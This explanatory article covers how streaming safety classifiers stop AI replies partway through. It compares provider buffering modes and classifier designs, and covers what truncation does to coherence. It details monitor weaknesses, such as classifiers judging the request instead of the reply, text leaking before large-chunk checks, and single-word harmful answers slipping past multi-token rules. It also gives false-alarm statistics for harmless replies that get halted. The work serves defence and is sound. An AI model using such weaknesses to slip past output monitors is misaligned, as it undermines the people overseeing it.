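# Stopping an AI in the middle of a reply: how it is done and what it does to coherence

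## What does it mean to stop an AI in the middle of a reply?

A mid-reply stop cuts off an AI system's answer while the system is still writing it. A person using a chatbot sees a few sentences appear and then stop, sometimes with a notice in place of the rest. Companies that run such services use these stops as a safeguard. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, checks the answer as it is written and stops it when the text looks likely to help someone do harm. The classifier has very little text to judge early on, but if it waits until late in the answer, the reader has already seen most of it. Whenever the stop comes, it leaves a partial answer that people or programs may go on to use.

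### One token at a time

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply as a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The model computes each token tᵢ from the user's prompt and the earlier tokens, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, and adds it to the end until the reply is complete. A checker can't read ahead during this process because only the part written so far, called the prefix, exists.

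A service can send the whole reply once the model finishes it, which is the default for developers who build on OpenAI's models. It can also stream the reply, sending each piece as the model produces it, so that a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on. Services stream because people dislike waiting. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization*, streaming is the single most effective way to shorten the wait, and cuts it to a second or less. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 ran at roughly 65 tokens a second, according to its *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets*. At that speed, a user waiting for a 400-token reply without streaming would see an empty screen for about six seconds.

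Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands by OpenAI's estimate, but users do not see it in full. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, explains that developers receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Both companies count the trace towards the limit on a reply's length, so a reply can reach the limit before its first visible word. A classifier that reads the trace can also stop a reply before the user sees any of it.

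### Who or what can end a reply

Most replies end because the model has finished. Services label each reply with the reason generation ended, and the lists of labels give a fairly good picture of the ways a reply can break off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons: the natural end, a length limit set by the developer, a full context window (the most text the model can take into account at once), a string of characters the developer chose as a stopping point, a call to an outside tool such as a search engine, a pause in a long run of such calls, and a stop by a safety classifier. The list in OpenAI's *Streaming events* is less detailed and uses the same label for the natural end and the developer's stop string. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which documents Amazon's cloud service for language models, has separate labels for a guardrail's intervention and for filtered content.

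A program can read these labels, but a person looking at the screen won't see them unless the application shows a notice. Anthropic advises developers to show one when a reply hits a length limit.

Users can also stop a reply by pressing a button or, in voice applications, by talking. The system described in OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* detects the user's speech, cancels the reply in progress and starts a new one.

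Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses "refusal" to mean a stop that a classifier imposes partway through a reply. The label doesn't apply when the model itself declines a request, which produces an ordinary, complete piece of text. The difference matters for coherence because a model that declines, even one that changes course halfway through an answer, can write a sentence to explain the change, while a classifier cuts the reply off without one.

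Classifiers differ in what they read. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, distinguish a text monitor, a second language model that reads what goes into and comes out of the generator, from a probe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the generator's activations, the numbers the generator computes internally as it processes each token. Since the generator has to compute them anyway, a probe can score every token at little extra cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* makes the same case for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026)

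's own subject, cheap misuse classifiers that reuse the generator's internal features instead of having another language model process the full text.

Either kind of checker is a proxy for a fuller judgement that would take more time and effort, such as an expert's reading of the whole exchange against the service's rules. Operators often add a slower, more accurate model as a second stage because a probe alone tends to make more mistakes.

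### Before, during or after

An invented example helps to compare the points at which a check can act. A system administrator tells a coding assistant that staff passwords are eight lower-case letters, asks whether that is secure enough, and requests a script that makes everyone choose a new password. The full reply would be 400 tokens long, but a classifier stops it at token 130, partway through a line about stolen password files. At 65 tokens a second, this happens two seconds into the reply.

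A service can also check the request before the model replies. The user then has to wait for the check to finish, and AWS points out that streaming doesn't shorten that wait. OpenAI suggests starting the check and the reply at the same time and cancelling the reply if the request fails, so that the check doesn't delay requests that pass. But a check on the request can't take into account what the model goes on to write, and Li and colleagues observe that harmless requests sometimes draw harmful replies.

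A check on the finished reply can use the whole text, but it either delays the reply or lets the user see text before it has been checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes both options in the company's guardrail software. By default, every check finishes before the user sees any of the reply. In streaming mode, the output checks run while the text appears, so the user may briefly see material that breaks the rules. OpenAI also cautions that partial replies can be harder to evaluate, and its moderation scores arrive only once the full output exists.

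The mid-reply stop sits between these two. It saves time because the check runs while the model is generating the reply. If generation takes time T and a check afterwards takes time C, a user who waits for both waits T + C. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total for a probe that runs alongside the generator as max(T, C), which is T when the probe is faster. Stopping a reply does not recall text that has already been sent. With the "stream first" setting in NVIDIA's guardrail software, the user receives everything up to the block, and the stream then closes with an error message. Alternatively, the service can buffer the reply, holding back each chunk of text until a check has cleared it.

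For the administrator's reply, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Added wait before the first word | Text on screen if the check stops the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Check the request, then generate | Length of the check | None |
| Stream at once and score every token | None | About 130 tokens |
| Release the reply in checked chunks of 50 tokens | About 0.8 seconds, plus the check | 100 tokens |
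| Generate everything, check, then show | About 6 seconds, plus the check | None |
| Stream at once and check at the end | None | All 400 tokens |

Stopping at token 130 keeps the remaining 270 tokens from the reader and saves the compute needed to generate them. How much this helps depends on where in the reply the harm is.

### Four senses of coherence

The 130 tokens now on the administrator's screen contain an opening sentence and the start of a script with explanatory comments. According to the comments, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, and an outsider trying ten a second at the login page would need some 660 years to try them all. A command then locks every staff account. A new comment begins "With a stolen copy of the password file, an attacker", and the text ends there.

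The missing 270 tokens would have finished the calculation. Someone with the file can test perhaps ten billion guesses a second on their own machine, so they would try every possibility in about 21 seconds. Further commands would then have sent each employee a reset link and unlocked the accounts.

Whether this fragment is coherent depends on what "coherent" means. Textual coherence means that the text makes sense to a reader, and this fragment mostly does, because the prose is clear and only the last line breaks off. If the reply had been cut one line earlier, the wording would not have shown that it was incomplete, and the administrator might have taken the fragment for the complete answer.

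Coherence of reasoning concerns whether the unfinished working leads to the right answer. The figures on the screen are all correct, but they suggest that eight letters are plenty, which is wrong because the deciding case came second, after the cut. A model that had to answer from a reasoning trace cut at the same place could make the same mistake.

Conversational coherence concerns the turns that follow the stop. Suppose the administrator types "So 660 years is fine?" The model has no record of the figure if the application has deleted the halted turn, but keeping the turn leaves the text that triggered the classifier in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the stop, or to clear the history, because continuing without a reset brings further refusals. In voice systems, the model may instead have produced more speech than the user has heard.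 OpenAI's remedy is to delete the unplayed part from the record, so that a question like "what was that last thing?" refers to something the user heard.

The last sense of coherence is whether work in progress, meaning code, files and tool calls, is in a usable state. The administrator's fragment would still run. A command-line script of this kind executes line by line and skips comments, so it would lock out the whole staff and never reach the commands that let them back in. It would do less damage if it failed with an error. Half-written tool calls are easier to spot, and when a length limit cuts one off, Anthropic advises developers to repeat the request with a higher limit.

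### Thresholds, false alarms and missed harm

The administrator was protecting the company's own accounts, so the stop was a false alarm, meaning that the classifier halted a harmless reply. The opposite error is missed harm, when a harmful reply runs to its end. The classifier halts any reply whose score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harm but causes more false alarms.

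Li and colleagues split the setting in two. Their classifier gives each token a score c and counts the token as harmful if c reaches a threshold θ. The reply stops once k tokens have counted as harmful:

stop at the first token i for which #{ j ≤ i : cⱼ ≥ θ } ≥ k

With k = 1, a single flagged token stops the reply. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but misses more harm and lets more text through before any stop. They suggest a small k for children's services and a more lenient setting for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people. More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. With k = 1, a classifier that scores every token of a 400-token reply has 400 chances to end it by mistake.

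The classifier's false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies it stops, and its missed-harm rate is the share of harmful replies it lets finish. The share of stops that are mistaken also depends on how common harmful replies are. If 1,000 of a million replies are harmful, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1% and a missed-harm rate of 10% stops 900 harmful replies and 9,990 harmless ones. Its flag rate, the share of all replies it flags, is about 1.1%, and only about one in twelve of the replies it stops is harmful.

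Moving the threshold cannot remove every error of this kind. A thief with a stolen password file could send the administrator's request word for word and receive the same first 130 tokens. A classifier given only that text must give both replies the same score.

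## How can a classifier judge a reply that is not finished?

Most safety classifiers are trained on finished replies, each labeled harmful or harmless. In a streaming service, the same classifier has to score prefixes, and the first 130 tokens of the administrator's reply are a different kind of text from the full 400. Li and colleagues call judging a complete reply full detection and judging one in progress partial detection. They observe that early tools for partial detection ran a classifier built for complete replies on each prefix as though the reply had ended there.

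### What goes wrong with fragments

Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on whole replies, then tested them on complete replies and on the same replies as they streamed. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 for harmless replies. Their largest classifier, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 92.75 out of 100 on complete replies and 78.60 on streamed ones. It still caught 98% of the harmful streamed replies but also halted 37% of the harmless ones, even though it stopped a reply only after ten tokens had scored 0.9 or more.

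The make-up of the data suggests that the 7B classifier relied mostly on the request. In FineHarm, the dataset used in these tests, all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies answer a harmful request, as do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless replies. A rule that halted every reply to a harmful request would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies and halt 37.5% of the harmless ones, for a macro F1 of about 78.3. The classifier's results are almost the same. This doesn't prove that it ignored the replies, but it had the full request and only a few words of each reply to judge from.

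Existing safety classifiers have the same problem. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tested two openly available ones, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen and WildGuard-7B, on replies that included reasoning traces. Both scored above 95 F1 on the complete text, but when the text arrived one sentence at a time, each flagged about 45% of the harmless replies at some point before the end. Some of these false alarms come from checking each reply repeatedly.

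*FreoStream* (2026) attributes two failures of streaming classifiers to missing text: they halt sensitive but harmless replies, and they become less reliable against users who try to get round the safeguards.

### Labels for single tokens

Li and colleagues propose a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from labels on single tokens as well as on whole replies. Token labels are hard to get. They first compared how likely each token was under a safety-trained model and under an uncensored version of it, expecting harmful tokens to show a large gap. Then they asked a language model to make harmful replies harmless by deleting as few words as possible. Neither method gave labels that looked reasonable on inspection.

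The final method used a language model to mark the harmful sentences, then applied part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into nouns, verbs, prepositions and so on. It labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence as harmful and the remaining words as harmless.

The rule for labelling harmful words in FineHarm is crude. One reply about breaking into an email account contains the step "Find the victim's email address", and the rule labels "find", "email" and "address" as harmful. In a sentence such as "enter without the owner's consent", the word "without" makes the instruction harmful, but the rule labels it harmless because it is a preposition. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may miss meanings that depend on context. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.9 with these labels, compared with 92.8 with the deletion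 method and 89.9 with the likelihood method.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's scores are from the targets. The monitor's loss has three parts:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok measures errors on tokens and L_hol errors on the whole reply, while α and β set the balance. L_logic links the two levels by penalising a high score for the reply when no token has a high score. It equals −log(1 − h + h·m), where h is the score for the whole reply and m is the highest token score. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. Raising m to 0.9 cuts it to 0.09. Information about how the reply ends therefore affects the scores of earlier tokens during training. After training, the developers remove the part that scores whole replies and keep the token scores.

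The 7B monitor scored a macro F1 of 97.45 on streaming replies, higher than the ordinary 7B classifier scored on complete replies. With a threshold of 0.7 and a rule to stop at the fourth harmful token, it halted 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. It stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average, which is roughly the first 75 words of an average-length harmful reply in FineHarm (about 416 words).

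Those figures come from a fairly easy version of the task. Nearly every harmful reply in the data answers a harmful request, so the monitor mostly had to tell compliance from refusal, which is often clear from the opening words. The data contain too few harmful replies to harmless requests to show how the monitor would handle a conversation that starts out harmless and turns harmful partway through.

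### Reading the request instead of the reply

An early stop can be a sign of a bad classifier. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a streaming classifier on 478,532 replies and then tested whether its decisions depended on what the replies said. They wrote 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The classifier got only 13.9% of the pairs right, halting the harmful reply and letting the harmless one finish. It halted both replies in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%.

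The classifier never halted only the harmless reply in a pair. A classifier that read the replies badly would sometimes do so, so the researchers concluded that this one was judging the request, which both replies shared. In the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. That would count as excellent performance on a test that records only whether and how early the classifier stops a harmful reply.

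The cause was the training data, in which 97.8% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token. A classifier could do well on such data without learning to notice a change partway through. Lenin and colleagues therefore wrote another 106,043 replies in matched pairs. About half of the harmful ones began harmlessly. They labelled tokens as harmless until the harm began and as harmful after that, and gave extra weight to errors within 16 tokens of the change.

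Matching harmless replies with harmful counterparts was important. In an earlier trial without this matching, relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as harmless halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe.

Training on the new pairs alone made the classifier worse on standard tests, so the released version averages the internal weights of the old and new classifiers. Its average F1 on six public test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team designed the new training data partly around errors on those same test sets.

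In an earlier round of the work, averaging also made the classifier worse at detecting harm that began mid-reply. The averaged classifier detected 47.6% of it, while the version trained only on the pairs detected 72.6%. The averaged classifier still scored higher on the standard tests, 81.0 to 76.3. A developer who chooses a classifier by its standard test score may therefore get one that is worse at detecting the harm a mid-reply stop is meant to catch.

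### Learning without token labels

Token labels are expensive and, as FineHarm shows, hard to get right. Several designs start from whole-reply labels instead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, describe a probe from Alibaba that keeps a running memory of the evidence so far and updates it at each token:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new evidence

The value of z lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Strong evidence raises z and quickly overwrites the memory, while weak evidence barely changes it. (The full version adds a small step that extrapolates the latest change.)

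Kelp's training loss labels the first ten tokens of every reply harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole reply. In between, it penalises scores that jump about or fall after rising. The memory and the loss were both necessary. On a test set drawn from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, adding the memory to a simple probe raised F1 from 0.24 to 0.84 when only the final token's score counted. When any single token could halt the reply, F1 with the memory alone was 0.51, and adding the loss raised it to 0.83.

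Kelp's developers also tested it on replies from the generator it was guarding, whereas many earlier tests used old replies from other models. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or about 2% of generation time. However, a probe depends on the generator it was built for. Kelp worked nearly as well on a Qwen model when its training replies came from a larger Qwen model, but noticeably worse when they came from Llama, Meta's model family. The assumption that every reply begins harmlessly is also doubtful, since nearly all the harmful replies in HaloGuard 2.0's original training data were harmful from the first word.

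*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from whole-reply labels and refines them in stages into a target for each token. *NExT-Guard* uses no extra training. It argues that a good whole-reply classifier's internal representations already contain token-level signs of risk, and that training on token labels leads to overfitting, where a classifier does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. If that is right, part of the trouble with judging fragments comes from using only the classifier's final verdict and ignoring more useful information in its internal representations.

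### Anthropic's classifiers

The first streaming system Anthropic described, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the request and the reply. Anthropic generated their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The reply classifier scored the text at every token without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads the request and reply together. The request can show whether a reply such as "yes, about twice that amount" refers to flour or a poison.

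Judging the reply together with its request made the safeguard harder to defeat. Anthropic paid outside testers to seek detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 0.0187 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the older classifier and 0.0089 in the newer one. The newer classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the replies.

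To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which can halt the reply. The cheap stage can afford many false alarms because each of them costs only a second check. In the final version the cheap stage is a linear probe. At each token it multiplies the generator's activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

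p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations from all the generator's layers, W and b are learned, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The number before conversion is called a logit. A positive logit means the probe rates harmful as more likely than harmless, and a negative logit means the opposite.

During a month of trials on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's logit, weighted 0.55, with the larger classifier's, weighted 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so in tests the combination did better than either alone. The whole system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the older design. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the generator's own computation supplies a score for every token and an external model reasons about the flagged cases.

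### Why a harmless beginning should get a harmless score

The probe's training has to handle cases like the administrator and the thief, who get replies with the same first 130 tokens. Suppose both replies are in the training data and only the thief's, which goes on to give real help, is labeled "harmful".

The simplest approach gives every prefix the label of the finished reply. According to Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, this is how Anthropic trained its 2025 classifier. For the shared 130 tokens, the usual training loss then averages to

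−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on text that contains nothing harmful. The figure also depends on how the developer happened to mix the training data. If only one in a thousand replies with this beginning turned harmful in real use, the right probability would be 0.001.

Cunningham and colleagues fix this by weighting the tokens unequally. They first average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token has less influence. They then weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged logit and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ set to 1, as in their work, a position with z = 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with z = −4.

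The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a reply labelled "harmful" as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises later. In a harmless reply, a confident alarm at any point receives most of the weight and a large penalty. This suits a streaming service, where one false alarm is enough to end a good reply. In tests on about 7,000 earlier attempts to obtain weapons information, averaging and weighting each made the probe harder to defeat, and the two together worked best.

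A harmless score also describes the opening accurately. The classifier will score the reply again at the next token, so the score can stay low until harmful text appears. This allows some leakage, because the reader may see the first harmful words before the score has risen far enough. The weighted loss does little to prevent this, because a probe whose score rises 150 tokens after the harm begins can have nearly as low a loss as one whose score rises immediately.

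### Forecasting the rest of the reply

Kavumba and colleagues take the opposite approach with their classifier StreamGuard, which scores a prefix by where it is likely to lead. For a request x and the first t tokens of a reply, y₁…yₜ, the target is the expected harm of the completed reply:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation) ]

O is the score, between 0 and 1, that a whole-reply classifier gives the finished text, and E is the average of O over likely continuations. The developers estimate E by sampling because they can't list every continuation. For each training prefix, four language models write four continuations each, the classifier scores the 16 results, and the mean score becomes the target.

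The last line on the administrator's screen is "With a stolen copy of the password file, an attacker". If 14 of the 16 continuations explained why longer passwords are safer, two gave a thief usable help, and each was scored 0 or 1, the target would be 2/16, or 0.125. For "Here is how to read her messages without her knowing:", perhaps 15 of 16 continuations would be harmful, which gives a target of 0.94 before any instructions have appeared. StreamGuard can stop the reply at that line, while a classifier trained to find the point where harm begins should still score the line as harmless.

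This turns detection into forecasting, and a well-founded forecast can still be wrong in a particular case. If a prefix has a 60% chance of leading to harm, a service that stops there will cut off a harmless reply four times in ten. The single-label method is also a forecast, but it relies on one continuation per prefix, the one that happens to be in the training data. Averaging over 16 continuations keeps common openings such as "The" from getting a high score just because some harmful reply began that way.

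StreamGuard's closest rival in the tests was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier from Alibaba that learned to find the first harmful token. With 8 billion parameters each, and on 813 harmful replies, the results were as follows:

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
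| False alarms on harmless replies that sound risky (separate test) | 4.5% | 4.6% |

Forecasting has a modest advantage, but the test included few replies where it could help. In 91% of them, the harmful sentence came first, so there was no harmless opening from which to predict it.

The forecasts also depend on which model writes the continuations. The classifier stopped 93.8% of the harmful replies on time with continuations from a single Llama model, and 85.9% with continuations from a single Qwen model. Using the worst continuation instead of the mean raised the share stopped on time to 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. The sampling doesn't have to include the model that the classifier later guards. If that model is more cautious than the ones used for sampling, it may often continue safely where StreamGuard predicts harm.

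Comparing two models from the same Alibaba family shows roughly how much worse a classifier does when it judges unfinished replies. On the six test sets used for HaloGuard 2.0, the 8B version that reads complete replies averages 83.6 F1, and the 8B streaming version averages 80.4. StreamGuard, with the same number of parameters, reaches 81.9, which makes up a little under half of the difference.

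### Checking by the sentence

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to judge the reply less often, on more complete pieces of text. Yu and colleagues built SentGuard to check a reply at the end of each sentence. A small buffer holds each sentence back until the classifier has processed everything up to that point, while the generator carries on with the next sentence.

The developers trained the classifier first on complete replies, then on a mixture of complete replies and partial replies cut off at the end of a sentence. The training set, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. In harmful replies, the developers made more of the cuts near the sentence where the harm first appears. They also labelled some partial replies "uncertain", which lets a service choose whether to keep monitoring or step in.

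On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version of the classifier trained only on complete replies detected 61.3% of harmful replies within two sentences, and its first alarm came at sentence 8.9 on average. Adding prefixes to the training data raised detection to 88.7%, and the first alarm then came at sentence 2.6 on average. Across five test sets, the finished classifier detected 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences. It gave false alarms on 7.4% of harmless replies, with rates on individual test sets ranging from 4.5% to 15.2%.

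Checking adds little delay because the classifier checks one piece while the generator writes the next. In a simulation with pieces of about ten tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds. A generator that writes 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready, and only the last check adds delay. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a reply of 16 pieces. At 320 tokens a second, the classifier starts to fall behind, and the total delay rises to about 100 milliseconds even with overlapping.

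SentGuard uses punctuation to find its boundaries. The developers point out that audio has no punctuation, and a script like the administrator's has little.

### From scores to a stop

The service also needs a rule for when to act on the classifier's scores. The following ten words, with invented scores, show how much the rule matters. For simplicity, each word is one token. The first half is ordinary computer advice, in which "kill" means closing a program, and the harm begins at "steal".

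| Token | Word | Score | Scores of 0.7 or more so far | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| 2 | kill | 0.85 | 1 | – |
| 3 | the | 0.30 | 1 | – |
| 4 | frozen | 0.10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | process, | 0.05 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | then | 0.20 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | steal | 0.80 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | her | 0.75 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 9 | saved | 0.85 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 10 | passwords | 0.95 | 5 | 0.84 |

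With a threshold of 0.7, a single-token rule stops the reply at "kill", five tokens before any harm. A rule that requires two harmful tokens stops at "steal", where the harm begins, but only because it wrongly counted "kill" as harmful. The four-token rule that Li and colleagues chose for their monitor stops at "saved". A sliding average over four tokens stops at "passwords", and by then the user has seen the whole phrase unless the service has held it back.

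If the sentence had ended "then reopen her saved documents", and those words had all scored low, the single-token rule would still have stopped it at "kill". The other rules would have let it finish. But because the count of high scores never goes down, long replies are a problem. Suppose each token of a harmless 400-token reply has an independent 0.5% chance of a mistaken high score. A single-token rule would halt the reply 87% of the time, a two-token rule 59% and a four-token rule 14%. Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce this to about 1%. Real scores are not independent, since a sensitive passage tends to raise many of them together, so the benefit in practice is smaller.

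An average avoids the build-up because old scores drop out of it. In the table, "kill" has stopped affecting the average by the sixth token. Anthropic's probe averages logits instead of probabilities. A logit has no upper limit, so one extreme token can move the result further than it could in the table. In live use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

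Rules that average scores or require a long run of high scores work poorly on very short replies. If someone asks whether a dangerous plan would work, the harmful answer may be a single word, and a rule that needs several high scores in a row can never stop it. Lenin and colleagues warn that this failure does not show up in ordinary test scores because such replies are rare in the test sets. Their rule stops a reply at one score of at least 0.975 or at two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. In the table, it would stop at "her", one token after the harm begins.

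## What have services that check replies as they stream shown?

How much of a stopped reply the reader sees depends on both the stopping rule and whether the service buffers the reply. Under the four-token rule in the ten-word example, the reader has already seen "steal her saved" if the service sends each word as soon as it is generated. A service that buffers the reply could keep the whole phrase off the screen. Several large providers let developers choose either method. Providers publish far less about how often their classifiers stop replies by mistake.

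### Holding text back or showing it first

Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which sells access to OpenAI's models, checks text before sending it by default. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure collects part of the reply in a buffer, runs its filters on it, and then either releases the text or returns an error, so the reply arrives in blocks. Developers can switch to an "asynchronous filter", which sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided the application can remove text from the screen.

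Some developers dislike receiving text in blocks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes Azure's output as slow and arriving in big chunks. Users suggested turning on the asynchronous filter to fix this. In late 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* still listed that filter as a preview for customers with special approval. Microsoft has since opened it to all customers.

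Amazon's model service, Bedrock, offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, because text must be masked before it is sent. For Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks with outside tools, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives the default interval between checks as 50 characters, or roughly 12 tokens.

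NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a software package that developers add to their own applications. When a developer turns on streaming checks, the software by default shows users text before checking it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it collects 200 tokens in a buffer, sends them to the user and then checks them. The text waits for the buffer to fill whether it is shown before or after the check, so showing it before saves only the time the check takes. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so that it can judge a sentence split between two chunks, but instructions spread over 600 tokens would still reach the checker in pieces.

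Google has two separate systems, one of which is the set of filters built into its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes these. Developers can set filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but these are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information always run. By default, therefore, no filter stops a reply that gives instructions for making a weapon, though the model itself may decline to give them.

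Google's other system, Model Armor, screens text that an application sends to it. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes a real-time mode that checks each chunk as it arrives and a buffered mode that collects all the chunks and checks them together. Azure's buffer, by contrast, holds one part at a time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced streaming checks as a preview feature in May 2026.

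OpenAI leaves much of the checking to developers. Its *Moderation* explains how to request safety scores along with a reply. The model generates as usual, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI's guardrail software can either hold a reply until the checks finish or stream it while they run. The company recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

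OpenAI also runs its own checks for biology and cybersecurity, which may slow a reply or keep it from appearing, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. When a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can delay the stream while it runs further checks, and no tokens appear if the reply fails them.

OpenAI can also interrupt a stream that has already started. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, this can happen to organisations with "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI does not keep their data. Other customers can lose access after repeated suspicious requests, but OpenAI also acts on single requests from zero-retention organisations, presumably because it can't review their traffic later.

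| Service | What happens to text by default | Size of each check | Signal on a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Held until checked | Not given | Finish reason "content_filter", or an error |
| AWS Bedrock | Held until checked | 50 characters for agents | A label for a guardrail's intervention |
| Google Cloud, Gemini filters | Blocked text withheld | Not given | Finish reason such as "SAFETY", with empty content |
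| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Depends on the application | Whatever the application sends | A "match found" result |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Can stop after text has appeared | Not given | Error code "cyber_policy" |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Shown, then checked | 200 tokens, plus 50 reread | An error message in the stream |

### How much text gets out before a stop

The number of tokens checked at a time matters in both modes. Suppose a classifier flags token 130 of the administrator's reply, the check takes no time, and the model writes 65 tokens a second. The last column covers the general case, in which harm is equally likely to begin at any token in a chunk. If the service shows text before checking it, the reader sees an average of (c + 1)/2 harmful tokens from a chunk of c tokens.

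| Tokens per check | Time to fill the first chunk | On screen if held until checked | On screen if shown first | Average harmful tokens shown if shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 129 | 130 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.2 seconds | 120 | 132 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 seconds | 100 | 150 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 3.1 seconds | 0 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 300 | 4.6 seconds | 0 | 300 | 150.5 |

Holding text back in large chunks protects the reader but discards more harmless text. At 200 tokens per check, the administrator would see an empty screen for three seconds and then an error, even though nothing in the first 129 tokens was objectionable. Small chunks avoid this, but they give the classifier less new text to judge each time and require more computing. With NVIDIA's suggested low-latency setting, the checker reads 50 new tokens and rereads 20 each time, so it processes 40% more text than the user receives.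 With the default setting, it processes 25% more.

If the service keeps sending tokens while a check runs, a slow check lets more text through. At this speed, a half-second check would add about 33 tokens. All these figures also assume that the classifier detects the harm the first time it checks the harmful text.

Microsoft guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, at four characters per token, and more than half of the administrator's full reply. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model begins to supply them. The filter for copyrighted text flags a passage of 991 characters that Azure has already sent.

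Just before that, Azure had reported the same passage as safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An application that treated that first report as final would have been wrong, because the copyright result came separately.

### Stops that a program can miss

An application must recognise a stop before it can explain it or remove the text. When a classifier stops one of Anthropic's models, the response arrives with the web's standard success code and the category of the suspected violation, so developers who check only for errors will miss the stop. NVIDIA's software sends its error message through the same stream as the reply. NVIDIA's sample code prints each piece as it arrives, so an application that copied it unchanged would print the raw error after the half-finished answer.

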